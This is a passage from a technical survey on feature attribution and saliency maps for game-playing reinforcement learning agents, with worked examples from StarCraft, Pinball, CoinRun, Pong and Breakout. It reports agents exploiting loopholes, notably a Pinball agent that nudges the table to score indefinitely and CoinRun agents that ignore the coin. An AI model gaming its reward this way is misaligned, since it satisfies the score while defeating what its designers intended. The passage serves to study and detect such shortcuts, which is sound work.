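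Overlap between features can also reverse the sign of an attribution. Guan and Tung forecast each game from running averages of the teams' earlier results. When the model used only wins and losses, its mean squared error was 0.2230. Adding the leads in gold, kills and towers raised the error slightly, to 0.2242, and gave past wins a weight of −0.81. Because the model is linear in the log-odds of winning, integrated gradients would multiply each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. A team with a better record than the baseline would get a negative attribution for its wins, although the model as a whole favours strong teams. As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, the sum over the overlapping features is more meaningful than the separate attributions.

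*PandaSkill* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model that rates League of Legends players by their effect on the chance of winning. Without constraints, the model could lower a player's predicted chance of winning when their creep score, the number of computer-controlled units they killed, went up. One possible explanation is that the model's inputs also include how much gold the player earned. Of two players with the same gold, the one with more creep kills probably earned less from killing opponents. The negative effect would then accurately describe the model but be misleading as advice on how to play. *PandaSkill* prevents this by forcing each feature to affect the prediction in only one direction, which somewhat reduces performance.

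Overlap also distorts lists of top features. Suppose ten hero levels each contribute 0.02 to a prediction and the gold difference contributes 0.05. Gold ranks first, although the levels together contribute four times as much. Grouping related features before ranking them would correct this, but the researcher has to choose the groups.

### What zero means for gold, health and time

A baseline should carry no signal, but zero often carries a strong one in game statistics. A hero with zero health is dead, and a hero at zero distance from the Tyrant is standing on top of it. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) makes the same point about tabular data in general, where zero often has a specific meaning and may not represent a missing value.

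Scaling the gold difference can also make zero a misleading baseline. If a range of −10,000 to 10,000 is scaled to the interval from 0 to 1, zero represents the largest possible deficit and 0.5 represents equal gold. Suppose a team is 4,000 gold behind, which scales to 0.3, and a win predictor's output rises by 0.8 per unit of the scaled value. With a baseline of zero, gold's attribution is $0.8 \times 0.3 = +0.24$, so the deficit appears to favor a win. With a baseline of 0.5, the attribution is $0.8 \times (0.3 - 0.5) = -0.16$. Yang, Wang and colleagues scaled gold difference to the interval from 0 to 1 and used a baseline of zero, so their attributions probably compare each state with an extreme deficit.

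Time is difficult to handle because it changes how much other features matter. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that the winner became easier to predict until about 12.5 minutes into a match and harder after that, which they explain by both teams reaching the maximum level and equipment. Suppose a win predictor outputs $g(1-t)$, where $g$ is the gold lead (0 when even) and $t$ is the fraction of the match that has passed. At $g = 0.4$ and $t = 0.5$, the output is 0.2. With both baselines at zero, integrated gradients gives gold 0.3 and time −0.1. If the baseline uses the actual time instead, gold gets 0.2 and time gets 0. The second version compares the match with an even match at the same minute, which is probably the comparison a commentator has in mind.

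One could instead search for a baseline at which the network outputs roughly zero, as *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) does for a robot's model of its surroundings. But a near-zero output doesn't guarantee that the baseline's features are neutral. If a win predictor outputs zero for an even match, the search could find a state in which a large gold lead offsets several lost towers.

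An average input is a safer baseline. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) used the average cancer patient as its baseline because a patient with no information makes little sense. Another option is to average attributions over many real baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a particle-physics study in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. To explain a prediction at minute ten, a researcher can use states from other matches at minute ten as baselines, which keeps the time fixed and makes gold, levels and health typical of that stage.

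### Dividing credit among StarCraft units

*Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) avoids the zero baseline by using the states that actually follow in the game. Its method, QPD, uses attribution to train agents rather than to check what trained agents rely on.

In the StarCraft II battles, a separate agent controls each allied unit and sees only what is within its sight range. All the agents get the same reward, based on damage to the enemy, kills and victory, so the reward doesn't show whether a particular agent helped. During training, a joint value network called the critic takes the observations and actions of all the agents and estimates the team's future reward, $Q_{tot}$. QPD divides this estimate among the agents. Each agent then trains its own network to predict its share, and uses that network alone to choose actions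 in battle.

An earlier method, RUDDER, applied integrated gradients to reinforcement learning using a straight path to a vector of zeros. Yang, Hao and colleagues object that a game's state doesn't change along such a path. In the StarCraft benchmark, zeros also already have a meaning. *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the entries for a unit out of sight are set to 0, and an agent can't tell whether a missing teammate is dead or far away.

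QPD's path runs through the states and actions that followed in the recorded battle and ends at the final state $x_T$, where no future reward remains and the value should be zero. Straight lines connect each step to the next. If $x_k$ stands for all the observations and actions at step $k$, the current estimate is

$$Q_{tot}(x_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \big[\,Q_{tot}(x_k) - Q_{tot}(x_{k+1})\,\big]$$

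because all the intermediate terms cancel. Integrated gradients divides each bracket among the features, and an agent's share is the sum over its own observations and actions in all the brackets. The path stays close to real states, although halfway between two steps an agent may be half moving north and half attacking.

The shares depend on what happens later in the battle. Suppose the value is $x_1 x_2$, where each $x_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is alive and 0 if it is dead. On a straight path from both alive to both dead, each unit gets 1/2. If one unit dies before the other, the value falls from 1 to 0 at that step, so the unit that dies first gets all the credit. An agent trained on many such battles with a squared-error loss learns its average share, which is again 1/2 if both orders are equally common.

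Overlapping features remain a problem. When two units see the same enemy, its health appears in both of their observations, so either unit may get credit for weakening it, for reasons unrelated to what the units did.

Yang, Hao and colleagues trained QPD 12 times on each map. The table shows median win rates against the game's built-in AI at the "very difficult" setting for QPD and two other methods for dividing credit, QMIX and QTRAN. QMIX requires the team's value to rise whenever any agent's own value rises, and QTRAN relaxes this restriction.

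| Battle | QMIX | QTRAN | QPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines each | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 8 Marines each | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots each | 100% | 77% | 95% |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots each | 89% | 31% | 92% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots each | 16% | 0% | 85% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 0% | 0% | 8% |

QPD was slightly worse than QMIX on the three easiest maps and much better on the map with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. On that map, its Zealots learned to go around the enemy Zealots and attack the Stalkers behind them. The QMIX figures come from the benchmark's report, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. On the hardest map, QPD also trained for 50,000 battles instead of the usual 20,000.

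Yang, Hao and colleagues report no run with a straight path to zero, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of the path. They did vary the design of the critic and the number of points between successive steps. With too few points, training became unstable and win rates fell, but five points did about as well as 10 or 25. In the Honor of Kings study, by contrast, Fidelity hardly changed between 10 and 500 points on the whole path, probably because errors that would spoil a training target can leave a ranking of features unchanged.

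*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Shapley values to divide credit among agents on the same benchmark. It estimates each agent's value at each step from five random subsets of agents. Neither method checks which features a trained agent uses, and QPD adds up each agent's features before using the result.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) proposes a measure closer to such a check. It hides sets of features from the policy in one state, calculates how the expected return changes, and averages each feature's effect over the sets. A feature gets credit only if hiding it changes what the agent does. If an agent ignores its gold, gold would get zero credit, even if it is the best predictor of whether the agent will win.

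## Agents that win by an unintended feature: Pinball, CoinRun and Pong

Nobody knew in advance which features the Honor of Kings predictors relied on, so there was nothing to compare their attributions with. Agents with a known shortcut make a better test, because researchers have other evidence of how they play and can check whether a heatmap revealed the shortcut, could have revealed it or failed to reveal it. In Pinball, researchers found the shortcut through heatmaps. In CoinRun, the heatmaps were inconclusive, and an experiment settled the question. In Pong, the heatmaps made the agent look sensible.

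### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The study of the Pinball agent used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output $f(x)$ back from layer to layer until every pixel $p$ has a relevance score $R_p$. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, give its conservation rule as

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

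Each backward step divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, usually the activation of $i$ times the connection weight. The outer sum is needed because one unit can feed into several others.

As an invented example, take a unit with a relevance of 3 and three units, A, B and C, that feed into it.

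| Unit | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance, basic rule | Relevance, positive contributions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Under the basic rule, A gets 6/6 of the relevance, B gets 2/6 and C gets −2/6. The last column uses a common variant that counts only positive contributions, so A gets 6/8, B gets 2/8 and C gets none, although C lowered the activation. If C detected an enemy, a heatmap made with this variant would not show that the enemy lowers the output.

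Conservation means that the scores add up to the whole output, while completeness means that they add up to its difference from a baseline. LRP therefore needs no baseline, but its basic rule also credits the features with any part of the output that none of them produced. Suppose the unit in the example also had a constant bias of 6, which would double its activation from 6 to 12. The rule would still divide all of the unit's relevance among A, B and C, so they would get credit for the activation that came from the bias.

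This matters for DQN agents, whose outputs are estimated returns. If an agent expects 1,000 points whatever it does, and 10 more if it presses the right button, the heatmap for that button divides up 1,010 points, and very little of the heatmap explains why the agent chose that button.

### Pinball without flippers

The Pinball agent that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied outscored human players. After long training, its heatmaps concentrated on a few pixels that represent high-scoring switches. The flippers received no relevance, even though they are a human player's main way of controlling the ball.

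The researchers then watched the games in which these heatmaps occurred. The agent moved the ball near a switch without using the flippers and ran it over the switch four times, which activated a score multiplier. It then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch and scored indefinitely. A real pinball machine would soon respond to such strong nudges with a tilt, which ends the player's turn, but the agent had learned to stay within the limit programmed into the Atari version.

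The researchers found this shortcut because the heatmaps prompted them to look. Watching the games confirmed that the agent scored without the flippers, but not that the network responds to the switches, since the agent might find the right spot on the table by some other landmark. Erasing a switch from the screen while leaving it active in the game would test whether the network responds to seeing it.

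Anyone who watched the agent, or counted how often it used the flippers, could have noticed the trick without a heatmap. But the score gave no reason to look, because an agent that exploits a loophole can also have an excellent score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested another shortcut more directly, in an image classifier that had learned to recognise horses largely by a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. The equivalent test for Pinball would be to switch off nudging and see whether the agent can still score.

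The Pinball agent maximised the score it was trained on, so whether it did anything wrong is debatable. The trick still counts as a shortcut here because it might not work elsewhere. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the agent may do well only until someone updates the game to prevent excessive nudging.

They also automated part of the search for shortcuts, because reading thousands of heatmaps one at a time takes too long. Their procedure, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, so a person has only a few groups to inspect. Large gaps between the eigenvalues of the clustering indicate that the groups are distinct. Using it, they found that a second image classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the pictures, a shortcut they had missed when they read the heatmaps by hand.

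### CoinRun with a moved coin

The coin in CoinRun is normally next to the wall at the right end of the level, so an agent that collects every coin may have learned to look for coins or just to run to the right. To distinguish the two, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable place (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

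In the test levels, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this failure, reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

An agent can run into a randomly placed coin by accident, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The paper suggests that the extra 3.63 percentage points may come from avoiding monsters and lava better, and reports that the agent ran past coins without seeking them. The 59% success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often an agent that can't see the coin would hit it. Langosco and colleagues calculated such a base rate with an invisible coin. Their agents missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin may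 have had some influence on them.

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it, and doing so in more levels helped further. The size of the effect is surprising because an agent that ignores the coin loses so little reward. If it picks up about 55% of moved coins by accident, it misses 45% of the coins in 2% of the levels, or about 0.9% of all coins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound for the mouse and the cheese shows that training could easily stop before it corrects such a small loss, although it evidently didn't stop that early here.

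*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with a similar result. It also found that an agent trained with coins placed randomly in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

The range of positions needed to stop an agent from relying on location seems to depend on the game. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner, and it ignored the cheese when they moved it. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

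### What the CoinRun heatmaps could show

In 2020, Hilton and colleagues published attributions for the value output of a different CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues also made heatmaps of the value output, for an agent that ignored moved coins. They took the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel, blurred the result and looked at its size. They ignored the signs because buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value.

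The wall at the end of the level was prominent in these heatmaps, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally were too. Langosco and colleagues concluded only that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat. This reading is sensible because a gradient measures how sensitive the network's output is to an input, not how much that input contributed to the output.

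An intervention gave clearer evidence by comparing the network's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The value output therefore resembles the invented network that adds 2 points for the wall and nothing for the coin.

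Integrated gradients could have revealed this if the baseline had been the same frame without the coin, because the coin's attributions would then add up to the difference that the experiment measured. A black baseline might have overstated the coin's influence.

The policy chooses the agent's actions, so none of this explains where the agent runs. To study the policy, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. If the policy had the same target, the agent should have stopped there or come back after passing through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

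So the value output assigns a high value to the wall, while the policy just moves right. Anyone who used the value heatmap to explain the policy would have wrongly concluded that the agent heads for the wall, even though the heatmap was accurate about the value output.

Langosco and colleagues report no heatmap for the policy output, and one might not have revealed the shortcut. A general preference for moving right need not depend on anything on the screen. Suppose the logit for "right" is 3 points higher than the logit for "left" in every possible frame, including the baseline. Integrated gradients would then assign zero to every pixel, and the heatmap for the difference between the two logits would be blank. Obstacles would appear on a heatmap for "jump", because the agent has to react to them, but the rule that makes it run past the coin would not appear anywhere.

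The heatmap could still show that the coin contributes nothing to the policy, which would be a useful warning. But even if the coin did contribute, the agent might not leave its route to get it.

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. But in the training mazes, the colour and the shape belonged to the same pixels, so a heatmap that highlights the yellow line could look much the same whichever one the agent followed.

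### Pong by watching the opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Agents that beat the computer opponent had been common for years before Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered that some of them play by watching the opponent's paddle (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

The discovery came from SCoBots, agents whose decision rules people can read directly. They turn the screen into a list of objects and their properties, then calculate relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree. In one Pong state, the tree's action depended on the relative heights of the two paddles and very little on the ball's position.

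This happens because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every tenth frame, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The paddle is also easier to see because the ball flickers.

To check whether ordinary deep networks rely on the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent but let it keep playing. They tested agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. In the normal game, where the score runs from −21 to 21, the deep networks averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2. A human scored 14.6 and random play −20.7. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. DQN agents' scores dropped similarly.

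Heatmaps of the PPO and DQN agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from agents that track the ball and aim their shots past the opponent. The heatmaps did not show whether the agents used the opponent's paddle for aiming or in place of the ball.

Because of this result, Delfosse and colleagues doubt whether such heatmaps are faithful and detailed enough. The lack of detail seems to be the bigger problem. An agent could infer the height of an approaching ball from the opponent's paddle and still use the ball's horizontal position to time its own move. A faithful heatmap would then highlight both paddles and the ball, because all three affect the agent's actions. But it assigns credit to the ball as a patch of pixels, so it can't show whether the agent uses the ball's height, its horizontal position or both.

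Attribution could probably have found the shortcut with better inputs. If a network received the coordinates as separate numbers, as the SCoBots do, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle would each get their own attribution. With screen images, a researcher could use the same frame with the ball moved up or down as a baseline, then do the same with the opponent's paddle. This amounts to an intervention, and the researcher would already need to suspect the shortcut to choose these baselines.

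One objection to hiding the opponent is that the agents have never seen such screens, so the networks might fail because the picture is strange, not because they needed the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Another is that the game might be impossible to win without seeing the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues answered the second objection by training SCoBots without access to the opponent. These agents averaged 17.5 in the normal game and could also play with the opponent hidden.

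Another test, LazyEnemy, addresses the first objection by keeping the opponent visible. The opponent stops after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it back, so its paddle no longer shows the height of an approaching ball. Since the source code of Atari games isn't public, the researchers create such variations by editing the game's memory. *HackAtari* (2024) describes how they found the two memory cells that hold the opponent's position. Their program overwrites one of them, resetting the opponent's height to its previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

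Performance fell in this version too. A motionless opponent is still unfamiliar, but the screen shows the usual objects and they look the same as before, so the drop is less likely to be due to the picture looking strange. A more precise experiment would take a single state, move only the ball or only the opponent's paddle, and record which change makes the agent move differently.

### Easier versions of Atari games

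Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to many more games. They reason that a lower score on a harder game proves little, since people would also do worse. But if an agent does worse when the game is made easier, it must have learned something other than the skill the game requires.

The collection contains more than 224 variations of 33 games. In one version of the road-crossing game Freeway, all the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and their coconuts are gone. A version of Space Invaders moves the protective shields one or three pixels to the right, a shift that players may not notice.

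On about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent did significantly worse than on the original games. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than the others, still scored above human level on average, but it lost more than half of its performance on ten of the 15 games compared. The SCoBots' performance fell the least overall, by about 20%. Changes of colour don't affect them, but many changes to the rules still made them perform worse.

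About 130 people played the same 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. Human scores rose on 13 of the games, and rose a lot on 11 of those. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the altered game adds constant police chases but gives a larger reward for each robbery. They fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze has a different layout. Since everyone played the altered version last, extra practice may account for part of the gains.

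Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence for a specific shortcut is strong in Pong, where altering the opponent tests whether the agent relies on one particular feature, but weaker in a game like Freeway. An agent that fails when the cars are stationary might have learned to time its moves by a regular traffic pattern, or its network might give erratic outputs for any arrangement that didn't appear in training. Both are failures to generalise, but only the first is reliance on an unintended feature that attribution might identify.

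Altering the game shows that something is wrong, and comparing attributions from before and after the change could suggest which feature to alter next. Heatmaps of the original game alone are less useful, because highlighting every relevant object can persuade people that an agent plays for the right reasons, a finding from Pong that Blüml and colleagues repeat.

### Attention over the course of training

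The remaining approach turns heatmaps into numbers and tracks them while the agent learns. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already done this for agents learning Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. They divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average relevance of the whole screen. Relevance moved first to the ball and the paddle, and later to the corners of the wall, where the agents learned to dig tunnels.

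Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a general method. "Attention" here means the share of relevance that an object receives and has nothing to do with the attention layers of language models. The method runs LRP twice. The first pass goes from the output to the last hidden layer and keeps the smallest set of neurons $S$ that accounts for at least 90% of the relevance. The second goes from each of these neurons to the pixels. The attention to an object $o$ is

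$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R^{(k)}_o(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of 50 labelled frames, $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R^{(k)}_o$ is the relevance of the object's pixels to that neuron. For example, if two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball receives half of the first neuron's relevance and a fifth of the second's, the ball's attention in that frame is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.36$.

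The measure adds up all of an object's pixels, so a large wall of bricks can outrank a small ball just by being larger. This makes comparisons between objects unreliable. Comparisons between agents on the same frames are safer, because the bricks cover the same area for every agent. Using the same frames throughout training also means that any change in attention comes from a change in the network.

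The researchers trained agents on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man with four algorithms: DQN and its relative QR-DQN, which estimate returns, and the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. In Breakout, attention shifted early in training from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before the agents began to score noticeably better. The algorithms then diverged, and by the end of training the bricks received about 60% of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

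To find out whether this mattered for play, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}.$$

For DQN and QR-DQN agents, $\Delta r$ approached −1, a nearly complete failure, while for A2C and PPO agents it stayed near 0. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall above the bricks altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This control rules out the explanation that DQN agents fail whenever the screen looks different.

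This is good evidence that the attention measure can predict which agents a change will harm. It is harder to judge whether 60% attention to the bricks is excessive, because the bricks are part of the game and an estimate of the return should depend on how many are left. DQN's outputs are such estimates, while a policy network's outputs only have to rank the actions, which may explain some of the difference in attention. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. The unintended part is the dependence on the bricks' exact colour, which the attention figures could not have revealed without the colour test.

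Another experiment used a custom version of Pong with a second ball. A2C agents trained with a reward for hitting the second ball paid most attention to it. Agents trained without that reward concentrated on the ball that affected their reward, but still gave some attention to the second one.

In a further test, 20 agents from each version faced 100 situations in which they could reach only one of the two balls. They mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents from the version with the useless ball still sometimes went for it, though it could never earn them a point. Both the attention figures and this direct test of which ball the agents choose indicate an unintended reliance.

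The measure still can't detect the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found in Pong. Attention to the opponent's paddle also rises during training in the custom game, but one number per object can't show whether the agent is aiming past the opponent or using its paddle to locate the ball. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that labelling objects may obscure the relations between them, such as distance, which have no pixels of their own.

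The last example is a simulated muscle-driven arm that presses one of four coloured buttons when a display shows the matching colour. The agent receives an image and proprioception, the arm's sense of its own joints and forces. Agents attended more to proprioception than to vision. Since the buttons never moved, the agent could have memorised where each one was and used vision only for the display. When the researchers moved the buttons at random by 10 centimetres during training, new agents attended significantly more to the buttons.

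That fits the explanation that the original agents had memorised the button positions, but the new agents were trained differently and also scored far worse (an average of −4.5, against 76.4). A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents and record where they press.

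## Atari agents: testing what saliency maps claim

In the Pong and Breakout studies described above, researchers checked heatmaps by changing the game, but most papers that explain Atari agents with heatmaps skip this step. One popular method for making the heatmaps, from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how much the network's outputs change.

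### Blurring a patch of the screen

The agents were trained with A3C, so a single network outputs both a policy and a value. The network sees one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and keeps a memory of earlier frames. To perturb the frame $I_t$ around the pixel $(i,j)$, Greydanus and colleagues mix it with a blurred copy of itself:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

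Here $A(I_t)$ is the frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a Gaussian centered at $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The result is the original frame with one blurry spot. If the spot covers the ball in Pong, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels and makes its position less certain.

The saliency of that spot for the policy is

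$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u(I_{1:t})$ is the vector of logits after all the frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blurry spot in the last frame only. The saliency for the value is

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2.$$

Greydanus and colleagues calculate saliency for the policy and the value at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 positions per frame. They then enlarge the two maps to the size of the screen and draw the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

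Blurring part of the picture avoids the hard edges that a grey square would add. But blurring doesn't change an area of uniform colour, so that area's saliency is zero even if the agent relies on it being empty.

The formula for the policy also counts changes to the logits that don't affect what the agent does. Suppose the logits for left and right are 5 and 3, so the agent goes left with probability 0.88. Blurring one patch changes them to 4 and 2, which leaves the probability at 0.88. Blurring another changes them to 4 and 4, which lowers it to 0.5. Both patches have a saliency of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$ and appear in the same shade of blue. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

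Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the last frame, which leaves the network's memory intact. This matters for one of their conclusions about Pong. Their agent beat the computer opponent in over 95% of games, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent moved into position for this shot, the saliency map highlighted its paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent exploits the game's predictability by carrying out a precise series of actions. But the network may have computed the ball's course from earlier frames, in which case blurring the ball once would have little effect. Blurring the ball in every frame of its approach would help to separate the two explanations.

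### Planted hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether their maps could expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reasons. To create a shortcut, they encoded a strong expert agent's most probable action in a few pixels at the top of each frame. They then trained new agents to imitate the expert from these frames. They trained control agents the same way but with random values in those pixels, so these agents had to learn from the game itself.

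After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones had useful hints by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and showed that the agents with useful hints were responding to the hint pixels.

The researchers also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students had to say which agent had the more robust strategy.

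| | Agent with useful hints | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 21 students also named the hint pixels as the main thing the first agent looked at. Some still named the ball, because the map highlighted both in some frames.

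The planted pixels are good evidence that a blur map can reveal a shortcut, since the researchers knew the answer in advance. But they are an easy case because they were separate from the game's objects and no sensible player would look at them. The opponent's paddle in Pong is a harder case because an agent could have a good reason to respond to it.

The maps also helped in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers' agents played badly. They indicated that the agents weren't tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that an agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it. This finding holds even if the maps were wrong.

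### Claims that an experiment could refute

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found that checks of this kind were rare. Eleven of the papers used saliency maps as evidence about agents' behaviour, making 46 claims between them. All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with additional experimental evidence.

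One of the three concerned an agent suspected of memorising its route in Ms. Pac-Man. Researchers placed an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent ignored it. The claim at the other extreme was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

They recommend writing each claim in a fixed form:

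> {concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

For example, a saliency map for Breakout might highlight a gap in the brick wall. Such a tunnel lets the ball bounce around above the wall and destroy many bricks. The map alone doesn't show that the network represents tunnels as such, or that this makes the agent aim the ball at them, though it might suggest both.

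An experimenter can test such a claim by changing either the pixels or the game's state (the positions of the objects, the score and so on). The state determines the pixels, and the pixels determine the network's outputs. Saliency methods change only the pixels. When an experimenter blurs the ball, its coordinates in the game stay the same, and the resulting screen is one that the game would never draw. Changing the state and letting the game draw the screen avoids this problem. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change.

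| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the screen in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the agent to a new place |

A fat-hand change is meant to alter one thing but also alters something else that matters. The most useful changes for testing a claim about tunnels are semantics-preserving, such as moving a tunnel to the other side of the wall, where it is still a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues made such changes with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly.

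### A moved tunnel, an altered score and relocated enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. For each agent, they made gradient maps (which they call Jacobian saliency), the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and object saliency maps, which show how much the output changes when one object is painted over with the background colour.

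The Breakout experiment began with a frame in which the saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers mirrored the wall, then mirrored the ball and paddle as well, and neither version reproduced the original pattern. When they shifted the wall sideways in steps, the highlight on the tunnel weakened to the left and strengthened to the right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern was still not symmetric. They concluded that the highlight depends heavily on where the tunnel is.

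The evidence for this conclusion is a comparison of heatmaps by eye, and the experiment didn't measure where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's own character. Because the game is deterministic, an agent could use the score to track its progress along a memorised route. The researchers altered the score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran 50 games for each alteration and recorded the first 1,000 steps.

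All four changes affected the reward, often because the agent died earlier, and the two that made the score jump around clearly harmed play. But the saliency of the score over time stayed close to what it was in the unaltered game. For object saliency, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were 0.274, 0.142, 0.041 and 0.119, in the order above. For blur maps, they were between −0.10 and −0.02. For gradient maps, the reported correlations were between 0.261 and 0.286, which still account for less than a tenth of the variation.

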